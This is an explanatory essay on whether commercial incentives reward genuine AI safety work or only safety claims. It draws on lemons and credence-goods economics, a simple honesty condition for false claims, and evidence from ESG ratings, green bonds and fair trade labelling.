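# Do markets reward real AI safety or only the appearance of it?

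## When a market can reward safety

Market incentives for AI safety are the commercial gains and losses that give a company a reason to make its AI systems less dangerous. A developer with a good safety record may win more contracts, charge higher prices or raise money on better terms. But customers and investors seldom see how safe an AI system is. They rely on what its developer tells them, so their money may go to the developer that presents its safety most persuasively. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that if customers and investors will pay for safety, competitors have to match the safest company and the whole industry gets safer with little help from the law.

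Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of used cars, job applicants and repair garages. Their results explain fairly exactly when a market rewards a hidden quality and when it rewards the appearance of it.

### Performance and claims

Safety performance is how much a company's conduct lowers the chance or size of harm. A safety claim is anything a company says or shows to make others think it is safe, such as a policy, test report, label, pledge or advertisement. Claims can differ from performance, because a developer can do careful work without mentioning it or publish a policy and ignore it.

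Safetywashing means making an AI company, product or research result look safer than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word on 1 July 2022 in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It was modelled on greenwashing, environmentalists' earlier term for making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The word may be older, as a commenter on the post remembered often hearing "safety-washing" while working on AI ethics in 2018.

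Scholl's main example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that the figures came from a hostile book. Scholl did not treat all such behaviour as fraud. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do the environment a little good, and some of the people who put them up mean it, though Scholl suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities cost less. Scholl also described a new AI company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world, which the company called the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would make things worse, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website.

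That last case shows why safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A sceptic can measure a factory's carbon emissions in tonnes, but AI safety has no such unit, and researchers disagree about what counts as safety work. Some include making a chatbot less biased, while others reserve the word for preventing catastrophes. Scores on some safety benchmarks also rise simply because models become more capable. A person who accuses a developer of safetywashing may therefore have caught a deception, or may just favour a different approach to safety.

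### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of markets with hidden quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of cars for sale falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

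In Akerlof's worked example, the process continues until no cars are sold. Car quality varies evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. If the price is 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any other price, the average car on offer is likewise worth less to a buyer than the price.

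Akerlof concluded from this that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The damage includes the cheated buyer's loss and the honest business that never takes place. By the same argument, AI customers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will pay both the same. The careful developer bears the whole cost of its care, while most of the benefit goes to the industry's overall reputation.

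Used cars are an easy case in one respect, because the buyer soon learns a car's quality by driving it. A credence good has a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and the usual example is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, so that you know somebody replaced it.

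Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can observe the result, as when a car owner doesn't know which repair the car needs but can tell whether it runs afterwards. In the second, buyers know what they want but never learn whether they got it, as when a shopper pays for tuna caught without harming dolphins. AI safety mostly fits the second sense. A business that buys access to a model can see whether it writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon or how thoroughly the developer checked for this before release. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a developer was careful, because a careless one would probably have avoided disaster that year too.

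Developers know a good deal about their models that their customers do not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives as examples the data that went into a model, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Much of this stays private. The report adds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Unlike Akerlof's car dealers, a developer may therefore not know whether its own product is safe, and can make a false safety claim in good faith.

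In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues built a small market of this sort in the laboratory. Participants worked through three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about the systems, people relied on AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly. When the researchers displayed each system's accuracy score but hid a second quality score, participants avoided bad systems far more often. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

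Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. The encouraging result also depended on the researchers choosing which score to show and showing a true one. Real markets may lack this condition because, as Erlei and colleagues note, AI providers have reason to publish favourable information and hold back the rest.

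### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an honest seller can stand out, using the example of job applicants. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see a diploma. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Schooling costs the less productive group 1 per unit, in money and effort, and costs the more productive group half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

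A less productive applicant who gets the diploma ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 on offer without it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the productive applicants get the diploma, so the employer's rule turns out to be correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the two groups. Schooling sorts people in this example only because it costs them different amounts, since it teaches nobody anything useful. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the diploma would carry no information.

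Most safety claims look like weak signals, because a policy document or an advertisement costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one. A stronger signal would be something a careless developer could not risk, such as letting a hostile expert search its systems for faults or promising to pay for the damage they cause. Akerlof made a similar point about guarantees, which move the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller. A carmaker can offer them at little cost if its cars are good, but they would ruin it if its cars were bad.

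### The honesty condition

A short calculation shows how much checking a market needs before honest safety claims are more profitable than false ones. A company earns a commercial reward R if its safety claim is believed. Doing the safety work costs C, and making the claim (writing the report, running the advertisement) costs M. A company that makes the claim without doing the work has a probability p of being exposed. If it is exposed, it loses R and pays a further penalty F, such as a fine or damages.

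A company that does the work earns

R − C − M

and one that fakes it can expect to earn

(1 − p)R − pF − M.

Setting the first at least equal to the second and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves the honesty condition:

p(R + F) ≥ C.

In words, a faker's expected loss must be at least as large as what it saved by skipping the work. M drops out because both kinds of company pay it, so longer reports and more expensive campaigns do not in themselves favour the honest one, which is Spence's result in another form.

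Take R = 100, C = 60 and M = 5. If nobody checks, faking earns 95 and honesty earns 35. With a penalty of 50, the chance of detection has to reach 60/150, or 0.4, before honesty does as well. With no penalty beyond the lost reward it has to reach 0.6. Heavier penalties can make up for rarer checks:

| Penalty F | Chance of detection at which honesty pays as well as faking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.4 |
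| 200 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.1 |

Stronger demand for safety does not favour honesty on its own. If customers want safety more and R doubles to 200 while nobody checks, an honest company earns 135 and one that fakes safety earns 195, so the gap is still 60. A larger R favours honesty only if a company that fakes safety might lose it.

The calculation rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that an honest company never fails the check. If checks wrongly fail honest companies with probability e, the condition tightens to (p − e)(R + F) ≥ C. With a penalty of 50, an error rate of 0.1 raises the required detection rate from 0.4 to 0.5. The second assumption is that an exposed company loses the entire reward. Companies often keep part of it, because some customers stay and nobody takes back past revenue. If an exposed faker keeps half the reward, the required detection rate with a penalty of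 50 rises to 0.6. With no penalty, faking is more profitable even when detection is certain, because the company loses 50 but saves 60.

R must also cover C + M, which is 65 in the example, or no company will do the work voluntarily. If R falls to 50, with a penalty of 50 and a detection rate of 0.6, the honesty condition holds, but a company loses 15 whether it does the work or fakes it. Strict checking then deters false claims, but a sensible company does no safety work and makes no claim.

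### Who gets hurt

R depends heavily on who would suffer the harm. A company that uses an AI model to draft contracts loses money if the model invents a clause, so it will pay for a model that does so less often. External harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Clare and colleagues give the example of AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by not buying again, but victims of external harm can't do this because they were never customers.

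Suppose a safety measure costs 65 and prevents harm worth 200, 40 of it to buyers and 160 to strangers. Buyers who think only of themselves will pay at most 40 for the measure, so no company will adopt it unprompted, even though it is worth about three times its cost. Better inspection can't fix this, because inspection affects p and the problem is with R. A law that makes sellers pay for harm to strangers could fix it, and so could buyers who will pay extra to protect strangers. How many such buyers there are is an empirical question.

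Competition can also discourage safety. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which a model is very expensive to build but cheap to supply to each additional user. The leading company can then take most of the customers, which gives developers a strong incentive to cut corners on testing if doing so could put them in the lead. The report cites early commercial airlines, which ran on thin margins and sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low. Clare and colleagues similarly argue that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. In the honesty condition, C therefore includes the sales lost during testing, which may be its largest part in a close race.

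Both assessments also stress the delay before harm appears. Companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, comes years later, or is hard to trace to its source.

The case that a market can reward safety is mostly theoretical, with evidence from other industries. The 2025 assessment described direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking". A year later, Clare and colleagues noted that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

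### Reputation, liability and competition

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws on the economics of product safety, where scholars generally accept that market forces give companies some incentive to make safe products. An unsafe product damages its maker's reputation, which a company should take into account if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years. Product liability law adds to this incentive. The argument is explicitly limited, because safety failures can also hurt people who never used the product.

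Reputation seems likely to matter for AI developers. Spence's job applicants needed costly diplomas because each entered the market too rarely to build a record of truthfulness. The leading AI companies, however, are few and famous, and they sell to the same customers month after month. Bengio and colleagues allow that damage to trust could give developers stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. Buyers also appear to want safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites business polling and research that found safety and risk had become a leading obstacle to AI adoption, especially for agents, which act on a user's behalf. Those surveys are evidence about R, though mainly about the part that comes from buyers' fear of harm to themselves.

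Sellers can also lose business by staying silent about quality. If buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller discloses, the second-best then discloses so that buyers don't think it is worse than it is, and so on until only the worst seller stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing evidence from other markets, find that unravelling often stops partway because sellers choose what to reveal. Compulsory disclosure has worked better in some places. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew diners to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care had their intended effects but also made some providers choosier about their patients.

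Competition need not lower safety. In the theoretical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), rival companies that build products on the same AI model tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, while the AI model's supplier may invest too little.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the effects of reputation, liability and competition in an experiment with 936 people. Sellers offered a cheap and an expensive treatment for a problem that only they could diagnose, and the cheap one was worthless to a buyer with a serious problem. The researchers varied the rules and measured how much of the possible gain from trade the participants achieved. Without liability, reputation or competition, they achieved 18%. When sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem, the figure rose to 84%. It was 27% when buyers could recognise sellers they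 had dealt with before and 13% when they could choose among competing sellers, but neither result differed reliably from the 18% baseline. Competition lowered prices, but buyers often received an inadequate treatment.

Reputation and competition did better once buyers could at least see which treatment they had received. Visibility alone made no difference (16%), but adding competition raised the figure to 34%, and adding reputation as well raised it to 46%. This fits the honesty condition reasonably well, since competition and reputation can discipline a seller only if buyers have some information to judge the seller by.

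Liability may work less well for AI than it did in the laboratory, where the rule worked perfectly because the experiment prevented sellers from providing too little. A court has to establish what happened, and Clare and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user. Most buyers of AI safety will also learn less than the experiment's buyers, who always found out whether their problem had gone away.

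In the bare market, sellers faced no penalty for cheating, and a buyer who noticed that the problem remained could not recognise the seller in later rounds. Contrary to the standard theory, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Buyers could not identify these sellers, and on average buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market.

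## Sustainable funds and green bonds: what investors pay for

Sustainable investing means choosing investments partly for their effects on society and the environment. Most of the damage it aims to reduce is external harm. A saver gains almost nothing personally when a distant factory emits one tonne less of carbon dioxide, so paying extra for that reduction shows a willingness to protect strangers. Investors have put very large sums into such products, and economists have studied where the money went.

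### The globe ratings

In March 2016 Morningstar, a financial research company, began publishing sustainability ratings for more than 20,000 mutual funds, which together held over $8 trillion. It averaged company scores from the research firm Sustainalytics across each fund's holdings and ranked the fund against others of its type. The top 10% received five globes and the bottom 10% received one.

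*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) treated the launch as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that separates cause from coincidence about as well as a real experiment. It is usually hard to tell whether investors chose a fund for its sustainability or for something that tends to go with it, but here the funds stayed the same. Their holdings and the company scores were already public, but combining them took considerable effort, so the launch mainly made sustainability easy to see. In the nine months before the launch, the funds that would later be rated one globe and those that would be rated five had attracted similar amounts of money.

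In the 11 months after Morningstar launched its globe ratings, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size from new money, and one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimated that the ratings moved $24–32 billion into five-globe funds and $12–15 billion out of one-globe funds. The monthly effect was about as large as that of one extra star in Morningstar's older and better-known star rating.

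Investors responded only to the lowest and highest ratings. Flows did not detectably differ among funds with two, three or four globes. Morningstar also printed each fund's exact percentile in smaller type, but investors mostly ignored it, except that they pulled extra money out of the very worst funds. A fund that narrowly missed five globes was nearly identical to one that narrowly got them, yet its monthly flows were lower by about 0.6% of its size. A fund that improved from the middle of its category to just below the top tenth therefore attracted no detectable extra money.

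Investors could have bought the five-globe funds simply to make money, but in the early results these funds earned less than one-globe funds on every measure that Hartzmark and Sussman tried, by 0.16 to 0.56 percentage points a month. Some of these gaps could easily be chance, and 11 months is a short time to judge a fund.

To learn what investors expected, the researchers showed 269 business students and 576 online participants hypothetical funds with randomly assigned globes. Both groups thought five-globe funds would earn more and carry less risk. When they divided $1,000 between a fund and a savings account, the students put $108 more into a five-globe fund than into a one-globe fund. After adjusting for the returns and risks each student expected, the difference was $48. So more than half of the students' preference came from believing the sustainable fund was the better investment,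 and the rest looks like willingness to pay for sustainability itself.

The launch shows that a simple label from a trusted source can redirect billions of dollars within a year. Hartzmark and Sussman expected the flows to slow once investors had moved to the funds they preferred. Morningstar had anonymised the data, so the researchers could not see which shares the funds held or whether any company changed its conduct.

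### Ten times the impact for nearly the same price

A globe rating ranks a fund but doesn't measure how much good it does. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, tested whether investors would pay more for a larger effect. They offered members of a Dutch association of private investors two funds with the same past return and risk. One fund saved carbon dioxide and the other saved none. Half of the participants saw a saving of 0.5 tonnes for every €1,000 invested, and the other half saw a saving of 5 tonnes.

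The researchers varied the fees over a series of choices to measure how much extra each person would pay for the sustainable fund. The choices had consequences because the researchers made real €1,000 investments for ten randomly selected participants and paid for the corresponding carbon savings.

At equal fees, 93% of the 196 investors in the final sample preferred the sustainable fund. On average, investors in one group would pay €42.49 extra to save 0.5 tonnes, and those in the other would pay €48.78 extra to save 5 tonnes, a difference small enough to be chance. In the published version, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) write that investors do not pay "significantly more for more impact". The word "significantly" is warranted because, with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase, though not one anywhere near tenfold.

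The participants understood the numbers. Afterwards 95% could recall the exact tonnage, and those who saw the larger carbon saving judged it a more meaningful contribution to slowing climate change. The method could also detect a response to size when there was one. When the two funds differed in past returns instead of carbon, making the advantage ten times larger raised the average extra payment from €12.82 to €121.22. Experienced investors also paid little attention to the amount of carbon saved. A separate group of 118 wealthy "impact investors", who invest with the aim of doing good, would pay €48.38 for the small saving and €49.64 for the large one.

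When investors saw both savings side by side, they would pay somewhat more for the larger one, €40.07 for 5 tonnes compared with €31.09 for 0.5 tonnes. But another group, shown the same comparison with both savings cut to a tenth, would pay almost as much, €36.89 and €28.01. Investors apparently looked for the better option on the screen and gave little thought to how much it saved. Heeb and colleagues attribute this to "warm glow", the pleasant feeling of having chosen the sustainable option, which was about equally strong whatever the tonnage.

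Because buyers pay almost as much for a small real carbon saving as for a large one, sellers can do better by offering the small one. At the time of the experiment, a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide in the European Union's carbon market cost about €25 to €30. If a fund could save carbon at that price, the 0.5-tonne product would cost it at most €15 and bring in about €42, while the 5-tonne product would cost at least €125 and bring in about €49. By this rough calculation, the fund would profit only from the small saving. Stricter checking of the kind the honesty condition calls for would not change this, because the claims about both products are true.

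Heeb and colleagues discuss two experiments with a different result, in which participants paid more as the social benefit grew. In both, the benefit was a donation to charity, so participants could compare it directly with what they were giving up. Stating impact in money might therefore make investors more sensitive to its size. This is possible for carbon because it has a market price.

### What the ratings measure

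Few investors can inspect a company's factories or employment records, so many rely on ESG ratings, which are private firms' scores of companies or funds on environmental, social and governance issues. Governance covers how a company is run, including its board and executive pay. ESG raters charge the investors who use the ratings rather than the companies they rate, which removes one common incentive to inflate scores, but the raters still disagree a great deal.

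*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was lowest on governance, where correlations averaged 0.30. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, correlate at 0.99.

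To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 separate indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One rater counts lobbying, another leaves it out |
| Weight | 6% | Two raters count both, but one gives labour practices more importance |

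Measurement is a bigger problem than weights, and harder to fix. Investors can choose their own weights, but the raters disagree about the facts of the same company's conduct in the same category. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, which suggests that the rater's general impression of the company influenced the category scores.

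This disagreement between ratings weakens the incentive to improve. A company that cuts its injury rate may rise in one rating and stay the same in another, so it cannot predict how much the market will reward the work. Still, the six ratings, though noisy, could on average favor companies that behave better. Two other groups of researchers tested this by comparing the ratings with records of what companies had done.

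Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 ordinary funds run by the same financial institutions in the same years. The companies in the ESG funds had broken labour and environmental laws more often, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon for each dollar of revenue. Because the same institutions ran both kinds of fund, some institutions being better at picking companies than others can't explain these differences.

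Those companies nonetheless had higher ESG scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the scores rose with the amount of information a company volunteered, but were unrelated to its compliance record or emissions. ESG funds were also more likely to hold companies that disclosed their emissions, even though those companies emitted more. The funds charged higher fees than other funds from the same institutions and appeared to earn lower returns.

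Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample and found that 22 contained language that presented social or environmental issues as reasons to buy or avoid a share, without reference to financial consequences. This counts against the defence that ESG funds promise only to manage the financial risks of pollution or lawsuits, not to pick virtuous companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also tested whether the funds bought shares in badly behaved companies in order to reform them, and found no support for this.

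The funds may simply have followed the scores. *Aggregate Confusion* explains why scores are an unreliable guide. *Do mutual funds respond to mechanical changes in ESG ratings* finds that when a company's score rose for mechanical reasons, with no change in its conduct, ESG funds became more likely to add the company to their portfolios. Funds that already owned its shares did not buy more.

### Promises and the same data read twice

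Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, separated what companies promise from what they do. They used 169 pieces of ESG information on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020. They counted reports, policies (such as one on workplace safety), activities and targets as promises, and measured outcomes (such as the injury rate) and scandals as performance. They then ranked each company within its industry, separately for promises and performance.

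Companies' ratings rose with their promises but not with their performance. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in a company's promise score was associated with an increase of about a third of a standard deviation in its rating from Refinitiv, one of the large raters. The same increase in performance was associated with a slightly lower rating. Companies that promised more also did not perform better overall, even 15 years later. A portfolio of the best-rated tenth of companies in each industry had 40% higher emissions than the market and more than three times as many scandals.

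Bams and van der Kroft concluded that investors were paying companies to inflate their ratings. Their main evidence was a European Union directive that made large companies report more about sustainability without requiring them to perform any better. They compared German and Austrian companies, which had to comply, with Swiss companies, which did not, and found that the directive lowered the cost of capital (the return a company has to offer investors and lenders) by about 0.9 percentage points. But this result is hard to interpret, because fuller reporting can reassure investors in other ways, such as by reducing their uncertainty about a company's risks.

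Three years later, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) largely reversed their verdict. In the February 2026 version of the paper, which covers 9,130 companies up to 2022, they call the promises "aspirations" and argue that high scores often identify companies at an early stage of improvement. They report that aspirations from the previous four years do predict better performance now, and that the link is stronger for more recent ones. On this reading, sustainable investors are funding companies that are becoming cleaner.

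The central finding about ratings did not change. A company with policies and targets on carbon dioxide was rated 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the rater. Its actual emissions made no detectable difference to three of the four ratings. In the fourth, from S&P, cutting emissions by 1% raised the score by 0.00021 points, so a company would raise its score far more by announcing a target than by meeting it.

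Investors behaved like the raters. Bams and van der Kroft studied institutions that had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a set of UN-backed commitments. These institutions increased their holdings in a company by about 4.5% when its aspirations rose by one standard deviation, but did not respond to changes in its performance.

Whether this amounts to greenwashing depends on whether companies keep their promises, and the 2026 evidence on that is mixed. Companies followed through fastest on green investment and more slowly on emissions, where they may have to replace expensive equipment. Bams and van der Kroft found little evidence of follow-through on labour practices, business ethics, customer welfare or privacy, where investors' attention had not recently grown as much. This pattern fits the view that companies keep their promises when somebody is watching, though green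 investment may also be easier to carry out.

They also argue that greenwashing is an unlikely explanation because companies raised their aspirations after sustainable investors had bought in, and a company making empty claims to attract those investors would have made them beforehand. But a company may also make new promises to keep the investors it has. Patents are better evidence, because research costs money. After sustainable investors increased their stake in a company by one standard deviation, it received about 7% more patents for technology that limits climate change.

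### Green bonds and certification

Investors who buy shares or funds reward a company as a whole, whereas a green bond is tied to particular projects. The company borrows money and promises to spend it on something climate-friendly, such as a wind farm. A buyer cannot easily check that the money went there, or that the company would not have built the wind farm anyway, so a green bond is much like a credence good. Some issuers hire an independent body to certify the bond.

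Flammer (2020) used an event study to measure how listed companies' share prices respond to green bond announcements. In the two days around an announcement, the issuer's shares rose on average 0.67% more than the wider market's movement would explain, which is $67 million for a company worth $10 billion.

About two-thirds of the bonds were independently certified, and the gains seem to have depended on certification. *Green Bonds*, the same 2020 study, found statistically significant gains in share price and later environmental performance only for certified bonds. *Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) likewise found a stronger share-price response to certified bonds, and also to a company's first green bond, from which investors learn more than from later ones. After issuing the bonds, companies had lower carbon dioxide emissions and higher environmental ratings, and they attracted more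 long-term and green shareholders. The fall in emissions deserves more weight than the better ratings, because ratings closely follow companies' promises.

Flammer interprets green bonds as a signal of a company's commitment to the environment. Spence's argument about diplomas applies to this kind of borrowing because an outside check is a risk only for a company that does not intend to spend the money as promised. The evidence fits this account better than the idea that investors reward any green label.

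It does not establish that certification caused the improvement, because companies chose whether to certify, and those already planning to cut emissions had the most reason to do so. Certification might then have helped investors recognise the better companies without improving any company, which would still be useful in a market for lemons. Flammer (2023) also found that carbon emissions in American states tended to fall after the states issued green bonds, but their reasons for issuing the bonds may have affected emissions too.

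A green bond may also raise a company's share price without making its borrowing cheaper. Shareholders may see the bond as a good sign for the company's future, even if the bond's buyers demand the same interest as on any other bond. Bams and van der Kroft found no significant link between the share of a company owned by sustainable investors and either its bond yields or its interest costs. That result covers all of a company's debt, so it does not settle whether companies pay less interest on green bonds, but it gives little support to the idea that sustainable investors make borrowing cheaper for the companies they favour.

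### How much investors can change a company's costs

If sustainable investors sell a polluting company's shares, the price has to fall until other investors are willing to hold them. Those buyers then expect a higher return, so the company's cost of capital rises and it may build fewer polluting plants. Greener companies' cost of capital falls. The size of the effect depends on how big a discount the other investors demand. If green and polluting shares are close substitutes, they demand only a tiny discount, so the effect is small.

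The economists Berk and van Binsbergen turned this reasoning into a formula, which Bams and van der Kroft (2022) set out as follows:

change in cost of capital = premium × (S ÷ O) × f × (1 − ρ²)

The premium is the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen put at 6%. S is the wealth of sustainable investors, O is everyone else's wealth, and f is the fraction of companies that count as green, here 48.5%. The correlation between the returns of green and polluting shares is ρ. As ρ approaches 1, green and polluting shares become perfect substitutes and the effect disappears.

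The results are usually stated in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. With these assumptions the formula gives:

| Sustainable investors' share of wealth | Effect if ρ = 0.97 | Effect if ρ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.35 basis points | 1.3 basis points |
| 33% | 8.5 basis points | 32 basis points |
| 50% | 17 basis points | 66 basis points |

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated differences in funding costs of 0.35 to 8.5 basis points. For a $100 million factory, that is $3,500 to $85,000 a year. Few companies would redesign a factory for that amount.

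Bams and van der Kroft replied in 2022 that the correlation could be lower. They found a correlation of 0.98 between the better-rated and worse-rated halves of companies, but 0.88 between the best-rated and worst-rated tenths, and argued that sustainable investors act mainly on the extremes. The globe experiment supports that argument. However, their figure of 32 basis points combines the correlation for the extreme tenths with the assumption that almost half of all companies are green. If only the top tenth counts as green, the same formula gives about 7 basis points.

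In the 2026 version, Bams and van der Kroft estimated the effect from share ownership instead. When sustainable investors' stake in a company rose by one standard deviation, or about 12.5 percentage points, its cost of equity (the return that shareholders require) was later 27 basis points lower, against an average of about 7.2%. This effect is several times larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's highest estimate, but it is less certain because sustainable investors may buy into companies whose prospects are already improving. One of the three methods used to estimate the cost of equity also showed no significant fall.

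The reduction appeared only among companies classed as "transitioning". Companies that already performed well did not benefit further from additional sustainable investors. Bams and van der Kroft explain that markets had already lowered these companies' costs while the companies were improving. But the "transitioning" category includes every company in the middle 60% of its industry for performance, whether or not it plans to improve, and makes up 74% of the sample. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about companies in transition than the name suggests.

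Even if investors greatly changed companies' cost of capital, they could favor the wrong companies. In *Counterproductive Impact Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue question whether making green companies larger reduces total emissions, and argue that pressure does the most good where emissions are high. A cement maker that emits a million tonnes a year saves 10,000 tonnes by cutting its emissions 1%, ten times what a software company that emits 1,000 tonnes could save by eliminating its emissions entirely. If investors abandon the cement maker, it may find it harder to pay for that improvement.

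Bams and van der Kroft accept this criticism of funding companies that are already green, and offer their results as an alternative. Among transitioning companies in heavily polluting industries such as mining and utilities, a one-standard-deviation larger stake for sustainable investors was associated with a 40-basis-point fall in the cost of equity. These companies also shifted their patenting towards climate technology. In cleaner industries, the fall was smaller and not clearly different from zero, and climate patents did not increase. If the pattern is causal, investors do the most good by backing polluters that are trying to change.

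This approach also depends on telling a sincere plan from an empty one, and many funds use ratings that do not distinguish between them. A patient investor could check patents, spending and later emissions, but green fund customers seem to overestimate what their money already achieves. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, surveyed retail investors and academic experts. The median retail investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median expert estimate was 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero.

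## Fair trade labels and crash tests: what shoppers pay for

Shoppers rely on labels and ratings to judge credence goods such as fair trade coffee and a car's crash protection. Fair trade coffee helps people whom the buyer will never meet, while crash protection helps the buyer and anyone else in the car.

### A label that helps strangers

Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in developing countries a minimum price and a premium, and prohibits forced and child labour on their farms. In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee. People may overstate what they would pay in a survey because answering costs them nothing. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, therefore tested what shoppers did with their own money.

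Researchers ran an experiment in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, which sold loose coffee beans from bins. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees. The other half used a placebo label of the same size and colour, with only the supplier's brand name on it. The two groups then swapped labels for another four weeks.

Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Some of the gain came from other coffees, since sales of the closest unlabelled substitute fell by about 9%. Both test coffees were Fair Trade certified throughout, so adding the label changed nothing for the farmers. The experiment measured how much a true claim raised sales, and a false one would presumably have raised them as much until somebody exposed it.

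In a second experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a sign that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" When the more expensive coffee went from $11.99 to $12.99, its sales rose by an estimated 2%, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about an eighth to a rise of nearly a fifth. Judging by earlier price promotions, the same increase without the label would have cut sales by about a third. But sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when it went from $10.99 to $11.99, apparently because many of its buyers switched to the only loose coffee that still cost $10.99.

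Some shoppers will therefore pay about 8% more to help strangers, but they have little idea how much they are helping. The certification rules set the farmers' premium at 20 cents a pound over the market price, whatever the store charged, so the extra dollar a pound was five times the premium. Hainmueller and colleagues also noted that studies of whether certification benefited farmers had been crude. For example, surveys that compared certified farmers with others did not account for other differences between the two groups.

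### Claims on packets and ratings of companies

Sales records cover far more products than an experiment can, but they make it harder to tell why people bought something. The consultancy McKinsey and the market research company NielsenIQ analysed American sales of 600,000 food, drink, personal-care and household products from 2017 to June 2022. McKinsey's *Consumers care about sustainability* (2023) reports that sales of products with environmental or social claims on the packet grew by 28% over the period, compared with 20% for products without such claims. Sales of products with several types of claim grew about twice as fast as sales of those with only one.

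These figures do not show that the claims caused the growth, because the two companies did not control for marketing, promotions or how widely shops stocked each product. They also did not check whether any claim was true, so a detergent counted as "eco-friendly" if the word was on the packet.

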